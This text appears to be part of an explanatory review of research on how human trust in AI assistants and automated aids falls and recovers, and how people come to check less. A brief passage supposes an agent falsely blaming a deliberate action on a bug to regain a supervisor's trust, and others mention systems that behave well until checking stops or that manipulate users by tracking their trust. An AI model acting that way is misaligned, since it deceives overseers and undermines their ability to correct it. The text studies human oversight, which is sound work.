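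A friendly manner may limit the loss of trust even without an explanation. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) gave 132 students 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and let them decide how many to invest through a chatbot, which research staff secretly operated. The chatbot lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds whatever the students did. Students whose chatbot spoke to them as a friend kept their investments steadier than those whose chatbot called them "master". Both groups had losses in the same rounds, so better performance by the friendly chatbot does not explain the extra trust.

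### When trust should not recover

Trust that returns without a fix is miscalibrated unless it had fallen too low, yet most of these studies treat more recovery as better. In the warehouse experiment, the robot got every third box wrong from start to finish, so any trust that an apology restored came back without any change in the robot. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot repairs trust but can't do the job any better, people may trust it when they should not. In the study by Pareek and colleagues, accuracy did improve after the model update, but only to its first-phase level, while trust rose above its first-phase level.

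An apology from a language model is also weak evidence that it will behave differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language-model agents played a game in which they could cooperate or defect, then apologise and compensate each other. Neither cooperative language nor compensation was consistently followed by better behaviour across the models. In two published exchanges, a Mistral model expressed regret in identical words but offered no compensation in one and three units in the other. People may still find compensation persuasive. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation restored trust better than other responses when a robot repeatedly let its partner down.

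Trust also recovers more fully when a harmful action looks like an accident. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a violation as an error restored every aspect of a partner's perceived trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice restored perceived ability but not benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners. This could be a problem for someone supervising an agent, because an agent that falsely blamed a deliberate action on a bug would regain more trust than one that told the truth. The supervisor would need evidence from outside the agent, such as logs or a test of the supposed fix, to know whether the explanation was true.

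Lasting distrust can also lead to mistakes. Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of answers right, and a company announces an update that is meant to raise its assistant's accuracy from 60% to 90%. Someone who still ignores the assistant will make 30 mistakes in 100 answers. Someone who accepts every answer will make 10 if the update worked and 40 if it didn't. Accepting the assistant's answers therefore leads to fewer mistakes on average if the update has more than a one in three chance of having worked. The calculation changes if a single mistake can do serious damage, as when an agent can delete a company's records.

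Distrust can also prevent people from discovering that a system has improved. In the hospital experiment, people with low trust sent the robot on its own only about half the time, and in the model, deliveries they steered themselves never restored their trust. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time would then need about 13 deliveries on average to regain high trust, compared with about six if people always sent it on its own. Someone who stops using a chatbot gets no new evidence about whether it has improved. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, employees who work around an improved robot may perform worse and even lose their jobs.

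Repair messages can improve calibration when a misunderstanding caused the loss of trust. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused to come when called because it was helping someone evacuate. Half of the players saw only "I'm busy", while the others learned the reason. Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the reason and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it. The explanation was true and the robot had done nothing wrong, so players were right to trust it again.

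It remains unclear whether users can tell a justified repair from an empty one. Every repair message in the study by Pareek and colleagues preceded a real improvement, but no message in the warehouse study did. To test this directly, researchers would have to give the same message to people whose assistant had improved and to people whose assistant had not, then count the wrong answers each group accepted.

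## How explanations change the rise and fall of trust

Some repair messages explain a mistake after the user has noticed it. Many assistants also give reasons with every answer, before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Explanations can affect trust in three ways.

Explanations can help users detect errors. If an assistant miscalculates when a lease ends but shows the start date it used, the tenant can notice that the start date is wrong. Explanations can also make an error easier to forgive by showing its cause. Someone who knows that a translation app struggles with handwriting may keep trusting it with printed menus after it garbles a handwritten one. But explanations can also make any answer more convincing. A fluent paragraph on why a mushroom is edible may reassure a forager whether or not the mushroom is poisonous.

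Each effect predicts something different:

| Effect of the explanation | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the user detect errors | Trust rises as usual, or more if the user can confirm the answer | The user is more likely to reject the answer, and trust falls |
| Makes errors forgivable | Little difference | The user notices the error, but trust falls less |
| Makes answers convincing | The user is more likely to accept the answer, and trust rises | The same, because the user is less likely to notice the error |

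Guo and Yang's tally of successes and failures gives a rough sense of how large these effects could be. In the earlier example, the assistant was 90% reliable and each failure counted three times as much as a success. Trust settled at 0.86 if the user noticed half of the errors and at 0.75 if they noticed all of them. If persuasive explanations meant the user noticed only a quarter, trust would settle at 0.93. If the user still noticed half but gave them no extra weight, it would settle at 0.95. Explanations that helped this user catch more errors would lower trust, so a rise in trust is not evidence that explanations are helping the user catch errors.

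### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. This explanation made students trust the aid more and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

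This is good evidence that explanations can make errors easier to forgive. The same explanation made people less likely to rely too little on good aids, but more likely to rely too much on bad ones.

Forgiving an error can be reasonable if its cause affects only some cases. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of slides showing open ground and 65% of slides showing dense trees, with equal numbers of each (these figures are invented). A student who doesn't know why the aid errs can only expect it to be right 80% of the time, its overall rate. If the student knows that dense trees cause errors, they can trust the aid at 95% on open ground and examine the tree slides more closely themselves. A mistake on a tree slide then need not lower their trust on other slides. In Lee and See's terms, the student's trust has become more specific.

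But people can also treat a cause as an excuse for errors in general and stop counting them. Dzindolet and colleagues found unwarranted trust, which suggests that at least some students did this. An apology that explains the error carries a similar risk.

### Reasons for individual answers

Unlike a general warning about an aid's weaknesses, explanations of individual answers could show users which answers are wrong. Several experiments have tested whether explanations do this.

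In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or not. Stated trust was higher with the accurate model and rose during the task. Human-like explanations made no general difference but increased trust in the accurate model.

*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for reliance. Participants estimated each jail sentence before and after seeing the model's advice. They relied more on advice with human-like explanations than on advice with abstract ones, but only when the model was accurate. A replication gave comparable results.

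Human-like explanations helped the accurate model but not the inaccurate one, which suggests that they don't simply make any advice more convincing. Perhaps the inaccurate model's advice was so far from people's own estimates that no style of explanation could make it convincing. Each person used only one model, and the results don't show whether people could pick out the accurate model's mistakes. People who rely more on an accurate model may also rely more on its occasional wrong answers. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one.

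*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong outputs from what participants took to be the same system. Researchers at Saarland University led the study, in which 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. The researchers based the correct scores on ratings by six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology.

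Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected each score. For the wrong scores, the bars were too negative as well. In one example, the chart showed the applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, but the CV listed an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the two could have seen that something was wrong.

The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, but the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. This fits the idea that explanations make wrong answers more convincing. The effect was small, though, as the correlations in the paper imply a gap of just under 3 points on a 100-point scale. People did notice that the wrong scores were off, moving about 27 points away from them on average, compared with 15 for the accurate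 ones.

Stated trust did not rise with the explanations. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. They did not make wrong scores more surprising, although the researchers had expected them to help in that way. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may persuade people whatever it contains, simply because it is there or because it gives them a feeling of understanding.

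The finding needs some caution because the researchers had predicted that the charts would help people detect errors, and they found the reverse in an exploratory analysis. The published p-value for the key interaction (below 0.001) also looks too small for the test statistic, which implies about 0.007, though that is still reasonably strong evidence. Every wrong score was much too low, so the study doesn't cover small errors or scores that were too high. It also tested only one kind of chart.

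### Explanations and evidence side by side

People can use an explanation to see how a system reached its answer, and evidence to judge the answer for themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people both in *Show me the evidence*. Each participant assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model predicted whether each claim was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two documents the model had used were available on the same screen.

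One group read explanations of the model's verdict, another read explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the model's prediction or do more research. Half the predictions were wrong.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
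| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

How often people used the predictions did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that explanations helped people spot errors or led them to accept more predictions. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can easily check the evidence.

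This result doesn't necessarily contradict the hiring study, whose participants also had the evidence in front of them, because the two studies measured different things. A 3-point shift on the hiring study's slider would rarely change a choice between using a prediction and doing more research. Overreliance was highest in the group that saw explanations of the verdict, as we would expect if explanations persuade people, although the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The tasks also differed, since a document can flatly contradict a verdict about windmills, while two reasonable people can read the same CV and disagree by 15 points.

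Trust may also affect what people read. In the fact-checking study, people who trusted the model more were more likely to say they had used its explanations (r = 0.26) and less likely to say they had used the evidence (r = −0.29). Trust accounts for only about 7% and 8% of the variation in these habits, so many people did not fit the pattern. If the pattern holds in everyday use, the people most likely to accept a wrong answer would also tend to check it against the assistant's own explanation.

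Trust may not have come first, because participants rated it at the end. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but others described losing trust when the model's verdict contradicted the evidence. Low trust may therefore lead people to read the evidence, but reading it may also lower their trust. The link between trust and following the model's advice is less clear, because the paper gives a positive correlation overall (r = 0.43) but a negative one within each of the three groups, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

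The participants had unusual encouragement to check, because they could open a document with one click and the researchers had told them to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. About 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies where assistants linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

### Runs of good and bad explanations

A persuasive explanation may lead a user to accept one wrong answer, but users who keep finding bad explanations could learn to discount them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people a mix of sound explanations and misleading ones that defended wrong answers. On average, people trusted the two kinds almost equally.

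During each task, people's trust depended mainly on the explanation they saw, and little of it carried over to the next task. But trust gradually declined when people repeatedly noticed bad explanations, and a run of good ones restored it. Most people's general trust in AI was about the same after the study as before. A minority trusted AI less afterwards, and a smaller group trusted it more.

The decline in trust depended on people noticing that an explanation was bad. Someone taken in by a misleading explanation counts it as good, so it helps restore the trust that earlier bad explanations damaged. A series of explanations that only seem good would probably have the same effect as a series of sound ones.

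Trust seems to carry over more from case to case in the legal experiments. Kahr and colleagues found that people's trust in earlier cases predicted their trust in later ones, and that trust and reliance influenced each other in later rounds. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since 20 similar legal cases give people more reason to generalise than questions from several fields. Some people are also more trusting than others, which would make their ratings correlate from case to case even if they learned nothing from experience. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, the thesis that includes the legal experiments, adds that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and leave them relying too much or too little for a time.

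### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

If trusting users accept too much and distrustful users reject too much, they may need different explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea with people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 questions, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct answer.

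Before the researchers changed anything, the doctors' trust clearly affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had at first disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The method then works as follows:

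1. After each question, the participant rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
2. If the rating is 4 or lower, the AI's next answer comes with a supporting explanation, which is three or four sentences on why the answer is right. The participant has to wait 15 seconds before answering.
3. If the rating is 9 or 10, the next answer comes with a counter-explanation, which gives one or two reasons why the answer could be wrong. In another version, the participant sees no explanation but has to pause for 10 seconds.
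4. If the rating is from 5 to 8, the participant sees only the AI's answer and confidence.

Supporting explanations given when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. Counter-explanations given when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Participants who got both kinds, each at the matching level of trust, did better overall than those who got only one.

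Pauses also reduced overreliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come simply from slowing people down. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking (it was doing no extra work) did not help.

Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and when the AI was overconfident, they left trusting users worse off than no explanation did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations met many misleading ones and stopped believing them. People may also pay less attention to constant warnings.

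The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The model generated 10 lines of reasoning for each question, and its most common answer became the advice. When trust was low, participants saw a line of reasoning that led to that answer. When trust was high, they saw one that led to the other answer, if the model had produced one.

| Measure | Moments compared | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
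|---|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | Low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance | High trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions | Low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are useful improvements, but trusting users still accepted 42% of the wrong answers they had at first disagreed with. Each group had only 30 people (20 for the doctors), and those who often felt high or low trust contributed most of the data. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the explanations may also have changed who later reported low or high trust. For example, if supporting explanations won over the more open-minded sceptics, only the more stubborn ones would remain in the low-trust figures for that group, making the explanations look less effective than they were. Other shifts could make them look more effective than they were.

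A working product would also need to know how much its user trusts it without asking after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One method was a running score:

new estimate = *r* × result + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The result is 1 when the AI is right and −1 when it is wrong, and *r* sets how quickly the estimate changes. For new participants, these estimates correlated at 0.43 with people's own ratings. The best estimate, which came from predicting the change in trust after each question, reached 0.51. None was good at identifying moments of high or low trust, which the method requires. Most of these estimates also depended on knowing whether each of the AI's answers was right, and an assistant with that information could often correct its answer instead.

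The fixed thresholds are also a problem, because high trust is sometimes justified. The simulated AI was right only 64% or 71% of the time, so a rating of 9 or 10 was probably too generous. If an assistant were right 97% of the time, the same rule would cast doubt on good answers for users who were right to trust it so highly. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability. They also warn that a system that tracks trust could manipulate its users, and recommend telling users that it tracks their trust.

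### When explanations steady trust and when they only raise it

Explanations are most likely to keep trust steady when users can check them against something other than the assistant. Users can then reject an answer if the reason for it is false, without losing trust in the assistant's other answers, and they have grounds to accept an answer when they can confirm the reason. In the hiring study, people could check the explanations with some effort, but on average the charts drew them towards the wrong scores. Being able to check an explanation is therefore not enough if it makes people feel they already understand.

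Knowing the cause of an error can also keep trust stable, if the cause is real and helps the user predict where the next error will occur. A vague explanation makes every failure easier to excuse. Explanations led students in Dzindolet's study to trust the aid more even when that trust was unwarranted, so an explanation can raise trust without improving its calibration.

When trust is already high, giving people reasons an answer might be wrong looks more promising than giving them reasons it might be right. The evidence comes from short experiments in which people learned the correct answer every time, and the main results are about reliance and accuracy rather than how steady trust became. It is also unclear whether warnings and displays of uncertainty keep working over weeks of use.

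For most everyday questions, showing the source is probably more useful than giving a longer justification. If someone asks an assistant whether they can deduct the cost of a home office, and the relevant tax rule appears beside the answer, they can compare the two. A well-written paragraph of reasoning would be easier to read, but it would give them little chance to notice that the assistant had used last year's rule.

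## Why people check less when an assistant seems reliable

Showing the source beside an answer helps only if people keep reading the source. Someone who checks ten tax answers against the rules and finds them all correct may check the next few less carefully or not at all. They will then notice fewer errors, so the assistant will seem more reliable than it is, and they will see even less reason to check.

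Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In one, good advice raises trust, so people put less effort into checking, and saving that effort is rewarding as long as nothing goes wrong. In the other, a failure lowers trust, and people check more again. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger. But it starts only when someone notices a failure, and in Guo and Yang's tally model, a failure after a long run of successes lowers trust only a little.

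### Complacency, automation bias and tiredness

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A plant operator who stops looking at the gauges because the alarm has always worked may be complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

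Complacency and automation bias overlap. Manzey and colleagues point out that someone who accepts advice without looking at the evidence behaves just like a complacent operator. A person is biased in a stricter sense if they read the contradictory evidence and still follow the advice.

People also miss things because they are tired or bored, whether or not a machine is helping them. Psychologists call the decline in detection during long periods of monitoring the vigilance decrement. A break may help with fatigue, but it won't make a rested supervisor check work they already trust.

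### Steady and varying reliability

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants did manual flight tasks and had to catch any faults that an automated monitoring system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

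Competition for attention explains this better than tiredness or boredom. People seem to have had less reason to look away from their other tasks when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it changed, because changes reminded them to check. People in both conditions had been working for the same time, and boredom should have been worst for those who only had to watch.

The experiment can't show that people were wrong to divide their attention in this way. Anyone with several tasks has to neglect each of them some of the time, so even a sensible supervisor would miss some failures. To show that people were complacent, researchers would need to know how much checking was worth doing.

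### What one failure does to checking

Manzey and colleagues measured the checking itself. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named the cause and offered to carry out the repair. Students could open the system's readings to verify the diagnosis before they confirmed it. For half of them, the aid's very first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many followed that last wrong diagnosis:

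| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail early on skipped 2.6% of the readings they needed, while the others skipped 8.0%.

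After the early failure, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed close to complete throughout. In the legal experiment by Kahr and colleagues, by contrast, reliance recovered soon after an early error. These results are compatible, because someone can go back to accepting most advice while still checking it.

The experiment supports the second loop better than the first. Students who saw no early failure trusted the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, but their checking did not decline significantly. If anything, 20 correct diagnoses were followed by fewer mistakes than five, though with 22 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Two hours in a laboratory may have been too short for the habit of not checking to form. The students had also just finished training that taught them to verify every diagnosis.

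### Looking without seeing

Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened every one, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings showed, four of the five got it wrong. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four couldn't recall what they had looked at.

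In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis had also opened all the information they needed to check it. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it did not.

Counting checks can overstate how carefully people supervise an assistant. Those 11 people would have looked careful in a log of opened readings, as would a programmer who opens every file an agent has changed but only scrolls to the bottom.

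Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an automated aid in simulated icing conditions. When the aid's advice was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something didn't fit. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing.

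The benefit of an early failure is compatible with that pessimism about training, because watching an aid fail is different from being told that it can. An earlier study from the same laboratory also found that people who had experienced failures during training were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it. The protection lasted throughout the two-hour experiment in 2012, but that is little evidence that it would last a month.

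### People guided by a language model

The aids in those experiments gave fixed diagnoses. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tracked trust and checking in people who took instructions from a language model. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlaid text and markers on their view of the room, and mixed coloured liquids on a small machine with pumps and sensors. They could ask the assistant what to do next or read a correct manual beside the chat window. The headset recorded how long they looked at each.

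In the first study, 18 people had the manual and an accurate assistant, and another 18 had only the manual. Among people with the assistant, average trust stayed at about 3.5 out of 5 across three tasks, while time spent looking at the manual rose from 151 seconds to 180 and then fell to 99. Practice explains the fall better than growing complacency does, because trust hardly changed and people without the assistant also read the manual much less by the third task (139 seconds, down from 281 in the first).

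In the second study, the assistant gave 18 new participants wrong instructions at three of the 16 steps in the first task and was fully accurate afterwards. Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Their trust developed differently from that of the seven who followed none:

| Wrong instructions followed | Before the tasks | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
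|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| None | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

We would expect this from the feedback loop. People who avoided the errors had presumably noticed them and lost trust, while those who acted on them mostly went on as before. Rejc also found that people who trusted the assistant more after the first task had followed more wrong instructions (ρ = 0.59). Because they rated their trust after the task, we can't tell from the correlation whether trust led people to follow errors or whether missing the errors preserved their trust. The two groups' changes in trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), which is unsurprising with so few people.

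The eye-tracking results are weaker than they look. Across all three tasks, people who trusted the assistant more spent less time looking at the manual (ρ = −0.33, p = 0.01) and more looking at the chat window. The p-values match 54 independent observations, but the data came from only 18 people, each counted three times. The first study found no such link. People who followed more wrong instructions had not looked at the manual any less, which could be another case of looking without seeing. The display also opened the relevant manual page whenever the assistant answered, so some of the time spent looking at the manual may not have been checking.

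### Rare errors are easy to miss

A supervisor can miss a machine's errors because they are rare, even without trusting the machine too much. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter T among Ls, or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task, done without automated advice, in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of the bags as when they appeared in 50%.

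The miss rate keeps rising as targets get rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The data came from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

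Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an earlier attempt to fix the problem in seven ways. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't work, so haste is not the whole explanation. Having two people search together didn't work either. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

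Wandering attention may account for much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T. The target appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets.

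The study did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as boredom, could partly explain the link. People were also slower to report that no target was there when their minds wandered, but faster when targets were rare, so people searching for something rare seem to give up sooner as well as lose focus.

Watching an agent is more like this kind of search than like the older vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signal in those experiments was brief and could vanish before anyone noticed it, while an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt usually stays on the screen too. The rarity of dangerous commands was probably part of the reason so few of Anthropic's testers refused the planted one, in addition to any trust they had in the agent.

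### When checking less makes sense

One view is that people check less because checking takes time, and that this is often the right decision rather than a weakness. Manzey and colleagues found some evidence for this in their first experiment. As the students gained practice, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening more than 90% of those they needed for a verdict. They most often skipped the laborious checks for complex faults, which required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

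A simple rule gives the point at which a check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check:

expected cost without a check = *pL*

expected cost with a check = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Checking is cheaper on average when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a shop owner has an agent enter supplier invoices. Checking an entry takes 20 cents' worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs €10 to fix. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.20 / (0.8 × 10), or 2.5%. At a 5% error rate, a check avoids an average of 40 cents in correction costs, so the owner should do it. At 1%, it avoids only 8 cents, so the owner should skip it.

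If rare errors are also harder to spot, *d* falls along with *p*. Checking a better assistant is then less valuable because the assistant makes fewer errors and each check catches a smaller share of them. At a 1% error rate, a check that catches only 30% of errors saves 3 cents.

Now suppose the owner checks every entry at first, and then an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%. The owner relaxes, checks about one entry in eight and catches 10% of the errors. Over 1,000 entries:

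| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 1 |
| Errors that slip through | 10 | 9 |
| Error rate the owner sees | 4% | 0.1% |

After the update, the agent makes a fifth as many errors, but almost as many reach the accounts as before. The owner is still better off, because the combined cost of checks and uncaught errors has fallen from €300 (€200 for checks and €100 for errors) to €115. Checking every entry would now cost €220. Even if the owner stopped checking entirely, only 10 errors would reach the accounts, the same number as before the update.

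By the last row, the true error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the rate the owner sees has fallen to a fortieth. An owner who believes the agent is wrong once in 1,000 entries will conclude that checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than €250, while at the true rate the threshold is €25. The owner will therefore skip a worthwhile check on an invoice where a mistake would cost €100, and will feel that experience justifies skipping it.

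### Where the rule breaks down

To apply the rule, people need to know the error rate, which they mostly learn by checking. A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent were wrong 2.5% of the time and each check caught 80% of errors, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 150 checks in a row found nothing. The owner would therefore need roughly 150 clean checks to be fairly confident that the error rate was below the threshold, and unchecked entries don't count towards that total. This means a check can be worth making for what it teaches the owner about the error rate, even when the loss it might prevent on that entry doesn't justify the effort.

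Clustered errors also make the calculation less reliable. Ten errors in 1,000 entries might be unrelated, or they might all come from one supplier whose date format the agent misreads. In the second case, checking the first bad entry could prevent the other nine, so that check is worth up to ten times what the rule suggests. Hundreds of correct entries from other suppliers are also little evidence that the agent will handle this supplier's entries correctly.

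Rare, severe losses cause the most trouble. If one action in 1,000 deletes something important, about three-quarters of users will get through their first 300 actions without seeing it happen, and they will conclude from experience that errors do little harm. If one in ten of the agent's errors costs €5,000 instead of €10, the average loss per error is €509, and at a 1% error rate a 20-cent check saves about €4. The owner who sensibly stopped checking when each error cost €10 should, in this case, check every entry. Checking is worth even more if a single €5,000 loss would close the shop.

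Knowing that a rare error is serious only partly helps people watch for it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people became faster and more accurate at finding rare targets when these earned a larger reward than common ones. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency affected the search more. A supervisor who understands that a deleted database is worse than a typo may still look mainly for typos, because they turn up more often.

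### If the other side responds

The shop owner's agent makes the same errors whether or not anyone checks. A company that sells AI might make its product less safe if customers never check, because safety costs money and those customers can't tell whether they are getting it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Trust or Check?* using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread as others copy them. They define trust as checking less often, so the model can treat trust as a choice that affects a user's payoff.

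Developers in the model are either always safe or always unsafe. Some users always adopt the system and never check, and some never adopt it. Others adopt it, check every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. A fourth kind starts out checking every round, but after a run of good results checks only occasionally, and goes back to full checking if it catches something bad. With a threshold of 10 good rounds and a 10% chance of checking after that, such a user makes about 19 checks in 100 rounds instead of 100. (A fifth kind does the reverse, checking a system it has come to distrust only now and then.)

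Users who check an AI system give its developer a reason to make it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its system, that safety costs it 2 and that the penalty for being unsafe is 1. If users never check, the developer earns 8 per round by being safe and 9 by being unsafe. If users check and leave when the system is unsafe, a safe developer still earns 8 per round, but an unsafe one earns 9 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.09 over 100 rounds.

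Yet once every developer is safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, because they avoid the burden of checking. Others copy them until nobody checks, and developers can again gain by being unsafe. This is the feedback loop at the scale of a market, and it doesn't require anyone to be careless or tired. Bashir and colleagues find that the model settles into one of three states: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, or safe systems that many people use. It reaches the third when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. They conclude that regulators should keep that burden low.

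These results come from a model and include no data from real users or companies. In the model, a check always reveals the truth and an unsafe developer is unsafe from the first round, so any user who checks at the start catches it immediately. The model leaves out developers that behave well until people stop checking and assistants that get worse after an update. In either case, early checks would find nothing wrong, and a user who had settled into checking one action in ten would then let through an average of nine bad actions before checking one.

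## Trust over weeks and years of use

A habit of not checking an assistant's answers may take weeks to form, but most experiments on trust end within two hours. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), researchers have mostly tested ways to reduce overreliance within single sessions and measured the results straight afterwards. People may have forgotten an assistant's last mistake when they return to it two days later, or they may not return because it disappointed them.

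The few longer studies also suggest that trust falls when an assistant starts making mistakes and can recover when the mistakes stop. Their evidence that first impressions last is weaker, and they do not show whether experienced users are right to forgive errors as readily as they seem to.

### Three house searches in a week

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues had 201 people look for housing on a mock website in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches. Each search showed 12 houses, only one of which met all the requirements, such as a shared room within a budget of €300. Participants earned 25 pence for finding it. They could go through the houses themselves or click a button to see a recommendation from an "intelligent system", which they could check against the requirements before submitting it.

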